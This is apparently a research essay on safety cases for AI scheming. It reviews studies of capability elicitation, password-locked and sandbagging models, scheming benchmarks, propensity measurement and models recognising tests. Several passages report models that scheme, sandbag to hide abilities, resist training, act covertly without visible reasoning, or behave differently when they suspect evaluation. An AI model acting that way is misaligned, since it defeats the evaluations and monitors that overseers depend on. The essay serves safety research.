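Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that no such measure can be objective. Their main example is a mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese. It may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and its run is consistent with all three. Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory deal with some of the problems Rajcic and Søgaard raise, such as a stone that counts as seeking cheese because nothing it could do would bring it any closer. But it doesn't help evaluators choose between goals that fit the same behavior.

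That choice matters for safety. If an agent blocks an administrator from interrupting a job, it may be trying to finish the job or to avoid being shut down, and these goals would lead to different behavior once the job is done. Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is stronger than a safety case needs, since evaluators can still measure how hard a model works towards a goal they have specified. But the conclusion does count against a developer's claim, based on such measurements, that a model has no goals of its own.

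Studies of models' internal workings have also concentrated on assigned goals. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder a list of small programming jobs and could usually read from its activations which job it would do next, several tokens before it began. They propose that the model keeps rereading the task description and comparing it with the work so far, rather than carrying its goal forward. If that is right, the goal comes from text that evaluators can read. The same account would not explain how a model keeps pursuing a goal that came from training, because that goal would not be written in the prompt.

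The model's occasional attraction to the useless key in Arghal and colleagues' grid is some evidence that training can leave a model drawn towards things nobody asked it to pursue. It is weak evidence about scheming, because the model usually ignored the key and had no plan to hide. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), researchers let models choose their own goals in a learning exercise. Most models chose easier goals than people did and repeated their choices more often. But the researchers had still designed the exercise and the set of goals.

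Tests with assigned goals are relevant to one route to harm, in which a model takes forbidden steps to achieve a goal that its operator gave it. Everitt and colleagues regard excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for this. Because the evaluators know the goal, they can measure how hard the model pursues it. A low score gives some reassurance about the tested conditions, but a developer who later changes the prompt, the software or the training has to measure goal-directedness again.

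## Can stronger elicitation rescue the inability argument?

When a prerequisite is partly an ability and partly a tendency, a model may fail a test only because it had no reason to try. Evaluators can give it a reason, so that the test measures only the ability. If they tell a sandboxed agent to escape and it fails despite trying as hard as it can, the developer's inability argument no longer depends on whether the agent would try without being told to. This works only if evaluators can get the model to try and can tell that it did.

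### Four ways to supply a tendency

The cheapest way is to state a goal forcefully in the prompt. Evaluators tell the model what to achieve and perhaps that the operator will replace it if it fails. This gives the model an objective, but the model may refuse, or accept the goal and not act on it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) treats choosing and acting as separate stages. Let p be the probability that a model with an assigned goal chooses the harmful option, q₁ the probability that it then takes the harmful action, and q₀ the probability that it takes that action after choosing to refuse. Then

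P(harmful action) = p q₁ + (1 − p) q₀

A strong goal may raise the probability that a model chooses the harmful option (p) while the probability that it follows through on that choice (q₁) stays low. If a model chose the harmful option in 90% of runs, followed through on 10% of those choices and never acted after refusing, it would take the harmful action in only 9% of runs. Evaluators who counted only actions might attribute the other 91% to a lack of skill.

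Evaluators can also give the model facts about its situation, such as what the monitors check or which file holds a setting. If it still fails, the cause is not that it lacked those facts or didn't look for them. But too much help can replace the ability that evaluators want to measure. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, and that a prompt isn't reasonable if it effectively provides the capability. To test French translation, evaluators may ask a model to imitate a professional translator, but they may not include a French–English dictionary. This line is harder to draw for situational awareness, because a deployed model may well have the equivalent of the dictionary. A safety case should therefore count what the model can do with the help it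 will have in deployment.

Tools and scaffolding (the software that prompts a model, stores its notes and runs its commands) give the model the means to act. They can also make up for a lack of persistence by sending it back to unfinished work. But evaluators still don't know how much better the next scaffold will be. Balesni and colleagues point out that elicitation techniques improve quickly and that their strength often depends on how much evaluators spend, so nobody can set fixed rules for how much elicitation is enough. The safety case also has to name the scaffold it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that DeepMind's did not.

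Finally, evaluators can fine-tune the model on examples of the task done well, so that it attempts the task out of habit and doesn't need to be persuaded. According to Balesni and colleagues, this reveals a model's best performance only if the model cannot resist the training, and the examples suit its strengths and come from a source at least as capable as the model at its best. If a model solves physics problems best by writing simulations but the examples all derive exact solutions, the training would steer it away from its better method, and its score would understate what it can do. Long tasks are also a problem because after a few steps the model may be in situations that none of the examples covered.

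### Password-locked models

To find out whether elicitation works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues built some by training language models with about seven billion parameters to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the score with the password as the benchmark for full recovery.

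For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model much less information about what the trainers want. On a fourth task, explaining mistakes in code, the models never reached the score they got with the password, probably because they could not imitate the reference explanations well.

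The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When they came from a mediocre model, the locked models overtook that model but stayed well short of their own hidden ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the examples came from an earlier Claude. The same problem affects tests of any ability in which a model may already exceed the people writing the examples.

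Evaluators who can't produce good answers may still be able to recognise them. They can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model's first attempts were so poor that there was little to reward.

These experiments may overstate how well elicitation works, because a password is a very simple reason for an ability to stay hidden. An ability that depends on circumstances in more complicated ways may be harder to bring out. In a small artificial task, models that were locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that were locked later.

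### The auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models had hidden capabilities, but evaluators normally don't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from AISI, tested whether evaluators could find out. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one set of tests unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the other three performed normally. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 hours of working time to identify the underperforming models. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models.

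The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. They were suspicious of all three normal models, and the only model they named as fit for deployment was sandbagging on most of the tests. In a second phase, with another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

Prompting had misled the blue team because some prompts, including ones unrelated to the task, raised the scores of normal models as much as those of sandbagging ones. Probes for deception did better but also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such probes vary from model to model and carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another.

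Fine-tuning worked much better. Training on just one worked example from a test brought out either sandbagging model's full performance on that test. The second sandbagging model underperformed only on the hacking exercises, and the blue team ran out of time to fine-tune it on those, so they did not detect its sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would have raised its score on those exercises by 35 percentage points.

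Examples from other tests improved the model that underperformed broadly, but made almost no difference to the model that underperformed only on hacking. Training models not to refuse requests had worked in some earlier studies, but it improved neither model here.

Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it, because normal models sometimes improved too. One gained ten percentage points on a set of hard science questions. This makes it harder to tell whether a model was underperforming, but it matters much less for an inability argument, which requires only the best score the model can reach. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers concentrate on robust elicitation for now. Training may also overstate the ability a model was hiding, which errs on the safe side for an inability argument. The model that gained 35 points on hacking from training on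 one example gained only 13 when given its password.

The method requires a correct example of the task under test. For open-ended work such as research, evaluators may be unable to write one and would have to hope that training on other tasks carries over. Reinforcement learning is the other option, but in *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist it and found that they could do so in biosecurity and AI research tasks. The auditing game also had only two sandbagging models in its main round. Both were built from the same base model and had learned a fixed rule in training. A model that had to reason about whether to underperform might be easier to catch, because evaluators could look for the reasoning, or its abilities might be harder to elicit.

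### What failure shows and what success shows

The previous experiments matter because the strength of an inability argument depends on how often elicitation works. Let s be the chance that elicitation brings out an ability in a model that has it, and suppose that a model without the ability always fails. If evaluators start out 30% confident that the model has the ability, then after a failure

P(ability | failure) = 0.3(1 − s) / [0.3(1 − s) + 0.7]

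| Chance s that elicitation works | Probability of the ability after a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17.6% |
| 90% | 4.1% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

To get below 1%, s has to be about 97.6%, and there is little evidence for a figure that high. Taylor and colleagues had only four sandbagging models, counting a practice round. Even if one-example training worked on all four, that would not establish such a high rate, because a method that works on only 47% of such models has a 5% chance of working on all four. They also say that ten models are too few for any statistical guarantee.

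Developers can raise their confidence in other ways, though these also have gaps. They can argue that the model is incapable of sandbagging, but Balesni and colleagues warn that this doesn't work when the test is for an ability that sandbagging requires. Scheming inability arguments rely on such tests. Developers can also test a series of models at regular steps in general ability and investigate any unexpected drop. Gemini 3 Pro would deserve a closer look by this standard, because its awareness and stealth results as a whole did not rise with its hacking results.

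With those reservations, failure after strong elicitation is good evidence of inability, because the tendency was active and the model still failed.

Success under elicitation shows only that the model has the ability, not how often the model would use it unprompted. The evaluators' prompt raised t in the product a × t(c), where t is the chance that the model tries. Without the prompt, t may fall to one in two or one in a million, and the test result would be the same in either case.

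*VirtualCrime* (2026) tests how language models behave as criminals in a simulated world. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally good at carrying out individual steps, but differed widely in how prone they were to excessive harm. Choosing the model with the lower ability score wouldn't remove a harmful tendency, and more training or a better scaffold might later make the model more able to act on it.

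### Testing with and without a goal

Tests for scheming have moved from the first kind of result to the second. In 2024 Apollo Research, which runs such tests, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o on 14 tasks about understanding itself and others. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model reasoned well about other people's beliefs when answering questions but lacked strong abilities when it had to apply such reasoning as an agent. Apollo judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

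That inability argument depended partly on a prerequisite that mixed ability with tendency. In five of the tasks, the model had to notice that it couldn't solve a problem without modifying itself or a future copy of itself, and then make the modification. A model might fail because it lacked the skill or because it never considered the option. According to the card, the agents were also basic, with "modest capability elicitation effort". By October, Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) described some public models, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, as capable of basic scheming, although people could see the scheming in the models' outputs.

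Apollo also built scenarios that year in which a model might scheme of its own accord. Each combined several possible causes, so it was hard to tell how much a strong goal in the prompt contributed. *SchemeArena* separates the causes across 400 scenarios. In each, an agent has an ordinary job it can finish honestly, and researchers can add a long-term goal (such as making itself hard to replace), a threat, hints about how to pursue the goal, or notice of monitoring.

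With none of these, an automated monitor labelled 22–32% of runs as scheming, depending on the model. A threat alone added 2–8 percentage points. A long-term goal raised the figure to 74–81%. With the goal, the agents used strategies they had mostly left unused without it, so a developer who had tested them only without a goal would have badly underestimated what they could do.

Hints had less regular effects. OpenAI's o1 schemed in 71% of runs with a light hint and 98% with a detailed one, so its honest runs under the light hint were hardly evidence that it couldn't scheme. Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed in 76% of runs with only a goal, but in 63% with a light hint and 69% with a detailed one. *SchemeArena* attributes Claude's resistance to alignment or other constraints on its behavior. Whatever the cause, the most forceful prompt may not produce a model's best attempt, so evaluators have to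 try several prompts and use the highest result.

The absolute rates are not very reliable. The researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed when given a goal and a hint, which pushes the rates up. They checked the monitor against human judgement and reported 100% recall (it missed no scheming), with accuracy and precision both at 83%. These figures are possible together only if the monitor labelled every transcript in the check as scheming. The check therefore gives no information about how well the monitor recognises an honest run, which matters most for the 22–32% rates. The models, which also included o4-mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, are all from 2025 or earlier.

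A stated goal also mattered in tests of a wider range of models. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models at AISI in 11 simulated workplaces, where a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing it. Stating a goal in the system prompt had one of the largest effects of the 12 features they varied.

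### Motives that nobody has listed

The first versions of those tests typically produced no misbehavior, and Järviniemi and colleagues had to modify them until some appeared. It is reassuring that the behavior was rare in the original conditions, but the need for changes also shows how much a result can depend on conditions evaluators happen not to try.

The 12 features fall into two groups of six. One group affects whether misbehavior would serve the model's purposes, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goal and what people want. The other includes the date, the amount of irrelevant text and instructions about acting independently. The two groups predicted misbehavior about equally well, so a developer who listed every motive a model might have would have covered only about half of what predicted misbehavior in these tests.

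Testing every combination is also infeasible, because the 12 features have between two and eight settings each, which makes about 7.4 million combinations for a single workplace. Järviniemi and colleagues collected over 600,000 samples across all the models and workplaces. They could still estimate the effect of each feature because their statistical model adds the separate effects together, but such an analysis could easily miss a tendency that becomes active only when three particular features coincide.

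A defender of stronger elicitation can reasonably reply that evaluators don't need to reproduce every motive, because an ability is the same whatever the motive for using it. If a model fails when one prompt makes it try as hard as it can, it would also fail with any other motive.

Evaluators cannot easily know whether the model tried as hard as it could. Encouragement alone did not bring Everitt and colleagues' tower-building model up to its estimated ability, and a model might work harder for a goal it acquired in training than for one given in a prompt.

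Fine-tuning doesn't settle the matter either, because it can bring out a skill without changing the inclination that kept it hidden. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, a LessWrong post, describes experiments on models that underperformed because their system prompts told them to. Training raised their scores only by weakening their general habit of following the system prompt, not by giving them an aversion to underperforming. The experimenters couldn't test whether the methods would work on models whose inclination came from training, because the models they built with such an inclination lost the behavior too easily.

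For an inability argument, it is enough for elicitation to reveal the skill as a side effect. But that is weaker evidence that the same method will work on the next model, which may underperform for different reasons.

### What the repair can do for 2026 models

The repair is most useful to a developer whose model fails even with a goal, the relevant facts, good tools and training. Few developers can still expect that result for scheming in general. Models from 2024 and 2025 schemed in most of *SchemeArena*'s scenarios once they had a goal, and current models are more capable. Strong elicitation would therefore probably show that the model can scheme, which puts the first factor in Balesni and colleagues' formula close to 1. That is important for the developer to know, but it means they can no longer make the inability argument.

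Gemini 3 Pro looks like an exception because it scored low on awareness and stealth, but the awareness tests left it to notice obstacles and act on its own. Evaluators could tell it that a setting is in its way and that it is allowed to change the setting. If it then succeeded, DeepMind could no longer count the original failure as an inability.

Stronger elicitation still helps with narrower claims. Balesni and colleagues distinguish scheming that a monitor can easily read in a model's outputs from scheming that the model disguises or carries out without writing it down. Apollo Research suggested in 2024 that developers of near-future models should limit inability arguments to the disguised and unwritten kinds, and to causing serious harm. Evaluators can supply the motive when they test for these abilities, as they do when they instruct a model to attempt sabotage, so a model's failure would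 be good evidence that it lacks the ability.

It is less clear whether the claim about illegible scheming still holds for the newest models. *SchemeArena* found some covert actions without any matching reasoning in every set-up, even in its older models. This doesn't prove that the models reasoned in secret, since they may have left their reasons out, but it makes the absence of visible reasoning weak evidence of inability.

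Any inability claim that survives strong elicitation will also hold only for a limited time, because developers are working to add many of the abilities the model is said to lack. The reviewers of DeepMind's case therefore recommend stating in advance what observed behavior would invalidate a safety case. For example, a developer could agree to withdraw the claim as soon as the model succeeds in any elicited test, even once in 200 attempts.

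## What evidence would show that the tendency is absent?

When strong elicitation shows that a model can cause a harm, the developer can still argue that the model won't. This is a claim about a tendency, so the evidence for it has to apply to circumstances that nobody tested, including those in which the model believes that nobody is testing it.

### A rate is only a sample

Evaluators usually write scenarios in which a model could misbehave and report how often it does, say in 4% of them. That rate depends on the scenarios as much as on the model.

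Suppose every scenario tempts the model to break a rule. Let θ be the strength of the model's inclination to break rules, and b the strength at which a model would give in to that temptation half the time. The chance of a breach is then

P(breach) = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory and a sets how steep the curve is. Take a model with θ = 0.5, and let a be 2. Under a weak temptation (b = 3) it breaks the rule 0.7% of the time, and under a strong one (b = 0) 73% of the time. A test with 95 weak temptations and 5 strong ones would give a rate of 4.3%. An even mixture would give 37% for the same model.

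Romero-Alvarado and colleagues add other reasons to distrust a single rate. Evaluators often ask models what they would do in a situation instead of putting them in it. If the scenarios also differ in difficulty, the rate reflects the model's ability as well as its tendency. Some scenarios may not involve the tendency, and good behavior in those is not evidence that it is absent.

A response curve records how often the behavior occurs at each step as evaluators raise the incentive, so it is more informative than a rate measured at one incentive level. If the rate stays at zero up to the strongest incentive the model could plausibly meet in deployment, and for some way beyond it, the developer has a safety margin. If the rate is zero at first but reaches 2% and then 15% at the last two steps, the early zeros occurred only because the incentives were weak.

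*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tests whether models keep refusing as pressure increases. The benchmark gives models harmless-sounding instructions for a robot in a laboratory or kitchen where carrying them out would be dangerous, such as putting a *Salmonella* culture in a fridge meant for reagents. When a model refused, a scripted operator pushed back up to three times, first reassuring the model, then claiming the authority to decide, and finally pointing out the downside of refusing and repeating the request. None of these replies added information about the hazard, so only the pressure changed. Across the six models, 41% of all unsafe episodes occurred because a model gave way after refusing, and a test without pushback would have missed them. In 74% of these cases, the model gave way at the first reassurance. The replies always came in the same order, though, so this doesn't show that reassurance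 is the most effective kind of pressure. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did not give way in any of 1,131 episodes with pushback.

Evaluators can also build the steps into the situation. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) describes scenarios with five adjustable features. The stakes range from easily reversible consequences to life-threatening ones, and the environment's resistance to forbidden actions ranges from blocking them to objecting but letting them through. An agent that gives up when blocked may persist when it meets only objections.

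It is not always obvious which of two incentives is stronger. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares two versions of each of 40 tasks, one that orders the agent to achieve an outcome and one that only gives it a performance target. Some models misbehaved only in the target version, even though an order seems like the stronger incentive.

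| Model | Misbehaved in both versions | Only when ordered | Only with a target | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 14 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 27 |

One proposed explanation is that an explicit order triggers a model's training to refuse, while a vague target doesn't. The numbers are small, but a developer who had tested GLM-5.1 only with orders would have missed 4 of the 11 tasks in which it misbehaved with a target. Evaluators therefore need curves for several incentives. The direction of the effect at least seems consistent for some incentives. Järviniemi and colleagues and an earlier study with similar environments both found that threats and conflicting goals increase unsanctioned behavior.

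### Measuring how much of a tendency a model has

A response curve describes one model on one task. To predict its behavior on other tasks, evaluators need a scale on which they can place both the model and the tasks. The bilogistic formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a product of two S-curves, provides one. In its complete form it is

P(success) = σ(a′r)⁻² · σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ))

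As before, θ is the strength of the tendency, and a model is likely to succeed when θ is between the limits b_l and b_u. Half the distance between the limits is r, and the adjusted slope is a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1. The first factor makes the curve peak at 1 however narrow the band is. The adjusted slope makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, so a model at either limit still succeeds about half the time.

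They explain the first factor with a model that prefers red things to blue ones and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to cause a mistake. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger preference would cause one. The band is narrower in the first case, but a model without the preference should get both right, so a narrow band should not lower the peak.

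Their question about three gambles ($10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500) can serve as a worked example. The limits on the scale of risk aversion are −3, beyond which a model is too reckless, and 1, beyond which it is too cautious. So r = 2. If a is 1, then a′ is 1.65 and the first factor is 1.075. Entering the levels of risk aversion that they measured when no prompt pushed the models either way gives these predictions:

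| Model | Measured risk aversion | Predicted chance of choosing the best gamble |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.34 | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 | −2.79 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B Llama version) | 1.10 | 49% |

Llama 3.2 and the DeepSeek model would both do poorly, but for opposite reasons. Making both models more cautious would improve Llama 3.2 and make the DeepSeek model worse. We could not see this difference from their scores on the gambles alone.

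To measure θ, the researchers gave each model about 250 multiple-choice questions for each tendency. They made the questions easy so that mistakes would come from the tendency rather than a lack of ability, and had GPT-4.1 estimate the limits for each question. They then found the value of θ that made the model's right and wrong answers most likely. Models differed a lot even before they were prompted to show a given level of a tendency, and not all of them followed the prompts. For one small Qwen model, the correlation between the level the prompt asked for and the measured level was only 0.41 for risk aversion and 0.30 for introversion.

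The method can't precisely estimate a model's inclination when its answers give too little information. When a prompt pushed OpenAI's o1 to be as unwilling as possible to answer beyond its knowledge, the estimate was −13.68 with an uncertainty of ±393, on a scale that normally runs from −3 to 3. A safety case has a similar problem if the model never misbehaves in any test, because the results show only that its inclination is below some level. Suppose a model resists a temptation of b = 0 in all 50 runs. Its true rate of giving in could still be 5.8%. With a = 2, that rate corresponds to an inclination of θ = −1.39, at which the model would give in to a much stronger temptation (b = −2) 77% of the time. To rule this out, evaluators have to test strong temptations as well as run more tests of moderate ones.

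Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested only four tendencies, none of them close to scheming. The October 2026 *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the method to 28, which it groups as follows:

- **Survival:** risk aversion and temporal discounting (preferring rewards that come sooner)
- **Needs:** intrinsic motivation and the needs for affiliation, achievement and power
- **Personality:** the five traits that psychologists most often use, such as conscientiousness
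- **Influence:** cooperativeness, competitiveness, altruism, narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and ultracrepidarianism
- **Values:** ten values, including conformity, security, power and self-direction

Machiavellianism and the need for power probably come closest to what a safety case for scheming needs. Conformity is also relevant, since a model that breaks its developer's rules is not conforming, but only 48 of the 8,376 questions test it. The question set omits curiosity, though a later version may add it. This omission matters for situational awareness because a curious agent would be more likely to read files about its own restrictions.

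The authors have not yet used the battery to measure any AI system. They had GPT-4o write the questions, each with an intended band, and asked GPT-5.1 to judge the bands without seeing the intended ones. Both limits of GPT-5.1's band matched the intended limits exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level for 83.2%. This shows that two language models read the definitions similarly, but nobody yet knows whether a score predicts what a model will do. The authors call for research on agents in particular, because they designed the questions for models that answer one question at a time. A model that chooses the honest option from a list of three might still act differently halfway through a week-long task.

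### Can the model tell that it is a test?

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. A model that recognises the test might behave better than usual because someone is watching, or worse because nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences.

Evaluation awareness is partly an ability and partly a tendency. A model has to be able to tell tests from real use, and it has to consider the question without being asked and let the answer affect what it does. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured only the ability in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. They had a pool of 20 questions, such as whether anyone would suffer if the model gave a slightly wrong answer. For each model, they chose the combination of up to five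 that worked best on a sample of the records, because questions that worked well for one model sometimes barely worked for another.

Li and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A model guessing at random would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among each company's models, the newest scored highest.

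Suppose a model misbehaves only when a situation seems real enough, and its ratings of how real tests and real tasks seem follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.89, it could set its threshold so that it misbehaved in 1% of tests and 28% of real tasks. With an AUROC of 0.76, the same 1% rate in tests would correspond to 9% of real tasks. An evaluator who assumed that the test rate also applied to real use would underestimate the real rate by a factor of 28 or 9.

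Li and colleagues treat their scores as upper limits because a model that can't recognise tests when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This inability argument would be good if the scores were near 0.5, but they aren't. The developer therefore also needs to know whether models consider the possibility of a test without being asked, which they list as an open problem. Li and colleagues also haven't tested whether models answer honestly, and a model that hid its ability to spot tests would score too low.

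The answer also depends on how evaluators phrase the question. GPT-5.4 almost always judged that a set of coding tasks came from a test when asked about their origin, but almost never when asked about the motive behind them. A model may recognise a benchmark and still treat the task as practical work.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what goes on inside a model with what it writes. For each of six open models, they built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. At the best point in each model, the probe distinguished benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. The models rarely wrote that they might be in a test. Another model scored their answers from 0 to 3 for stated awareness and gave 0 to at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

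The two measures also disagreed about individual prompts. Their correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a randomly chosen direction in the model's activations did as well as the probe. Therefore, if a model doesn't mention a test, evaluators can't conclude that it is unaware of one. The probe may have picked up some differences in topic and length between real conversations and benchmark questions, as well as the difference in purpose, although the matched pairs make this less likely.

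Models that visibly suspect a test often behave more cautiously. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran 55 harmful requests through Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, 500 times each, and sorted the runs by what the model wrote about a test in its reasoning. They chose the requests that made the model most suspicious, so the shares in the table are higher than they would be in general.

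| What the model suspected | Share of runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| A test of both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of an unspecified kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Across all these runs, the model refused 44.7% of the time, ten percentage points more than when it suspected nothing. Part of the difference may come from the requests themselves, since an obviously dangerous request could cause both suspicion and refusal.

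Zhuang and Aranguri took runs in which the model had not suspected a test, replaced one sentence of its reasoning with a suspicion that it was being tested, and let it continue from there. In the clearest comparison, the model refused 21.9 percentage points less often when the inserted suspicion was about a test of its ability to follow complex instructions than when it was about a test of its ability to refuse. One passage of the paper reports the shifts in the opposite direction, apparently because it swaps compliance and refusal, but the abstract and the discussion support the direction given here. Evaluators who report only how often a model suspects a test will miss the effect of what it thinks is being tested.

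The evidence is mixed on what models do when they suspect a test. In *SayDo*, Alt noticed that models in early versions often suspected a test when they met a hazard straight away, so he put one or two harmless tasks before each dangerous one. In the final version, the visible reasoning showed suspicion in 19% of hazardous episodes in which models gave a single answer, and in 6% of those in which they controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. The two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

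If this holds more generally, tests in simulation will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in real use. But Alt doesn't see a systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, DeepSeek's model reasoned that it was probably in a test, considered that refusing might be the right answer, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured bleach into acid. Some of the gap between 24% and 39% could also come from the setting rather than the suspicion, because models expressed suspicion about three times as often when they gave a single answer, and they were also safer in those settings.

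The setting had a larger effect than awareness. Alt gave models the same task and the same information in six forms, from a written question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 2% of episodes with the written question and 80% with the simulated arm. The average for all six models rose from 14% to 47%, although the three closed models showed no measurable increase. The models were mostly aware of the danger, since they had mentioned it before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes. The chat results alone would have given a developer good evidence that DeepSeek's model is safe in chat, but almost none about how it behaves when controlling a robot.

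### Ranking the other kinds of evidence

Developers have other ways to find out how a model will behave in real use. The list below ranks them by how much a developer could learn from a clean result before release, except for incidents in use, which come last because developers can learn from them only once people are using the model.

Tests built from deployment data, such as OpenAI's replays of real ChatGPT conversations, come closest to showing how a model behaves in ordinary use. The model being tested may still notice something odd, because another model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that models judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in these judgements, and regenerating up to nine of the last messages made little difference. Li and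 colleagues recommend using conversations with earlier models from the same family as the model being tested.

Developers can also check how realistic their tests seem to the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, where a model may have good reason to mention being tested. This supports the claim that stated suspicions didn't make Beam behave differently in tests than in real traffic. Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that unstated suspicions could be much more common than stated ones.

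Even a perfectly realistic replay covers only what people already use models for. For example, a developer about to offer a model that works alone for a week has no week-long records to replay.

**Suppressing the signs of awareness and retesting** is a more direct way to check whether a model behaves well because it recognizes the test. Researchers find the direction in the model's activations that distinguishes tests from real use, push the activations away from the "test" side, and run the test again. If the model still behaves well, it probably wasn't doing so because of the test. Alternatively, researchers can edit the model's written reasoning. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that explicit reasoning about being in a test can reduce covert actions in tests for scheming, and that removing this reasoning can increase them. In such cases, some of the good behavior came from the model's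 awareness of the test.

Researchers have checked the method on a model with a known habit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) in tests but not in real use. Pushing its activations towards real use made it write them less often. A model that had learned to behave well only in tests might respond similarly, but it might recognise tests in a more complicated way.

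Suspicion is also hard to remove. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut the suspicious sentence out of Qwen's reasoning and let the model continue, it expressed the same kind of suspicion again in 66% of the continuations, often in the very next sentence. When they pushed its activations away from awareness, 37.7% of the remaining suspicious runs still concerned a test of its safety, compared with 43.9% before. They mention earlier findings that unrelated changes to a model's activations can work as well as those meant to suppress awareness, and that the directions for awareness overlap with those for the user's intentions. A model that complies more often after suppression may therefore be doing so because it has become worse at recognising bad intentions. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which such changes to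 activations altered how often models complied with harmful requests, but those results alone don't establish the cause.

A clean result after suppressing the model's awareness of being tested is evidence that the tendency is absent only if the developer can show that the suppression worked. Such a result is still better evidence than a clean result from an ordinary test, which doesn't address that awareness.

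Interpretability could in principle reveal an inclination that a model hasn't acted on. At present it is better at confirming a suspicion than at ruling one out, because a probe detects only what its makers trained it to find. Heidari and colleagues could build a probe for test awareness because they could write prompts that clearly suggested a test or a real user, but nobody can write matched examples of a goal that a model has acquired by accident and never expressed. *Xeno-Interpretability* notes that detecting a test, changing behavior because of it, and having an internal sign of it can vary partly independently. Finding no internal sign of awareness therefore doesn't rule out that a model adapts its behavior to tests.

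**Training records** show what might have produced a tendency, such as rewards that a model could earn by deceiving people. A developer could argue that a model trained only on short tasks had little reason to develop long-term goals. Such training makes some tendencies less likely, but training also has effects that nobody intended. Heidari and colleagues traced evaluation awareness through the training of two Olmo models with published intermediate versions. After the initial training on text, the models already distinguished internally between tests and real use. This distinction became clearer during training on example answers and then remained stable. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

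The records can also show whether a model was trained on documents about the tests it will take. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence that knowing how evaluations work may make a model act more safely in them, even if it never mentions being in one. A developer who finds such documents has a reason to trust the test results less. Finding none removes one reason for doubt but doesn't show that the model lacks the tendency.

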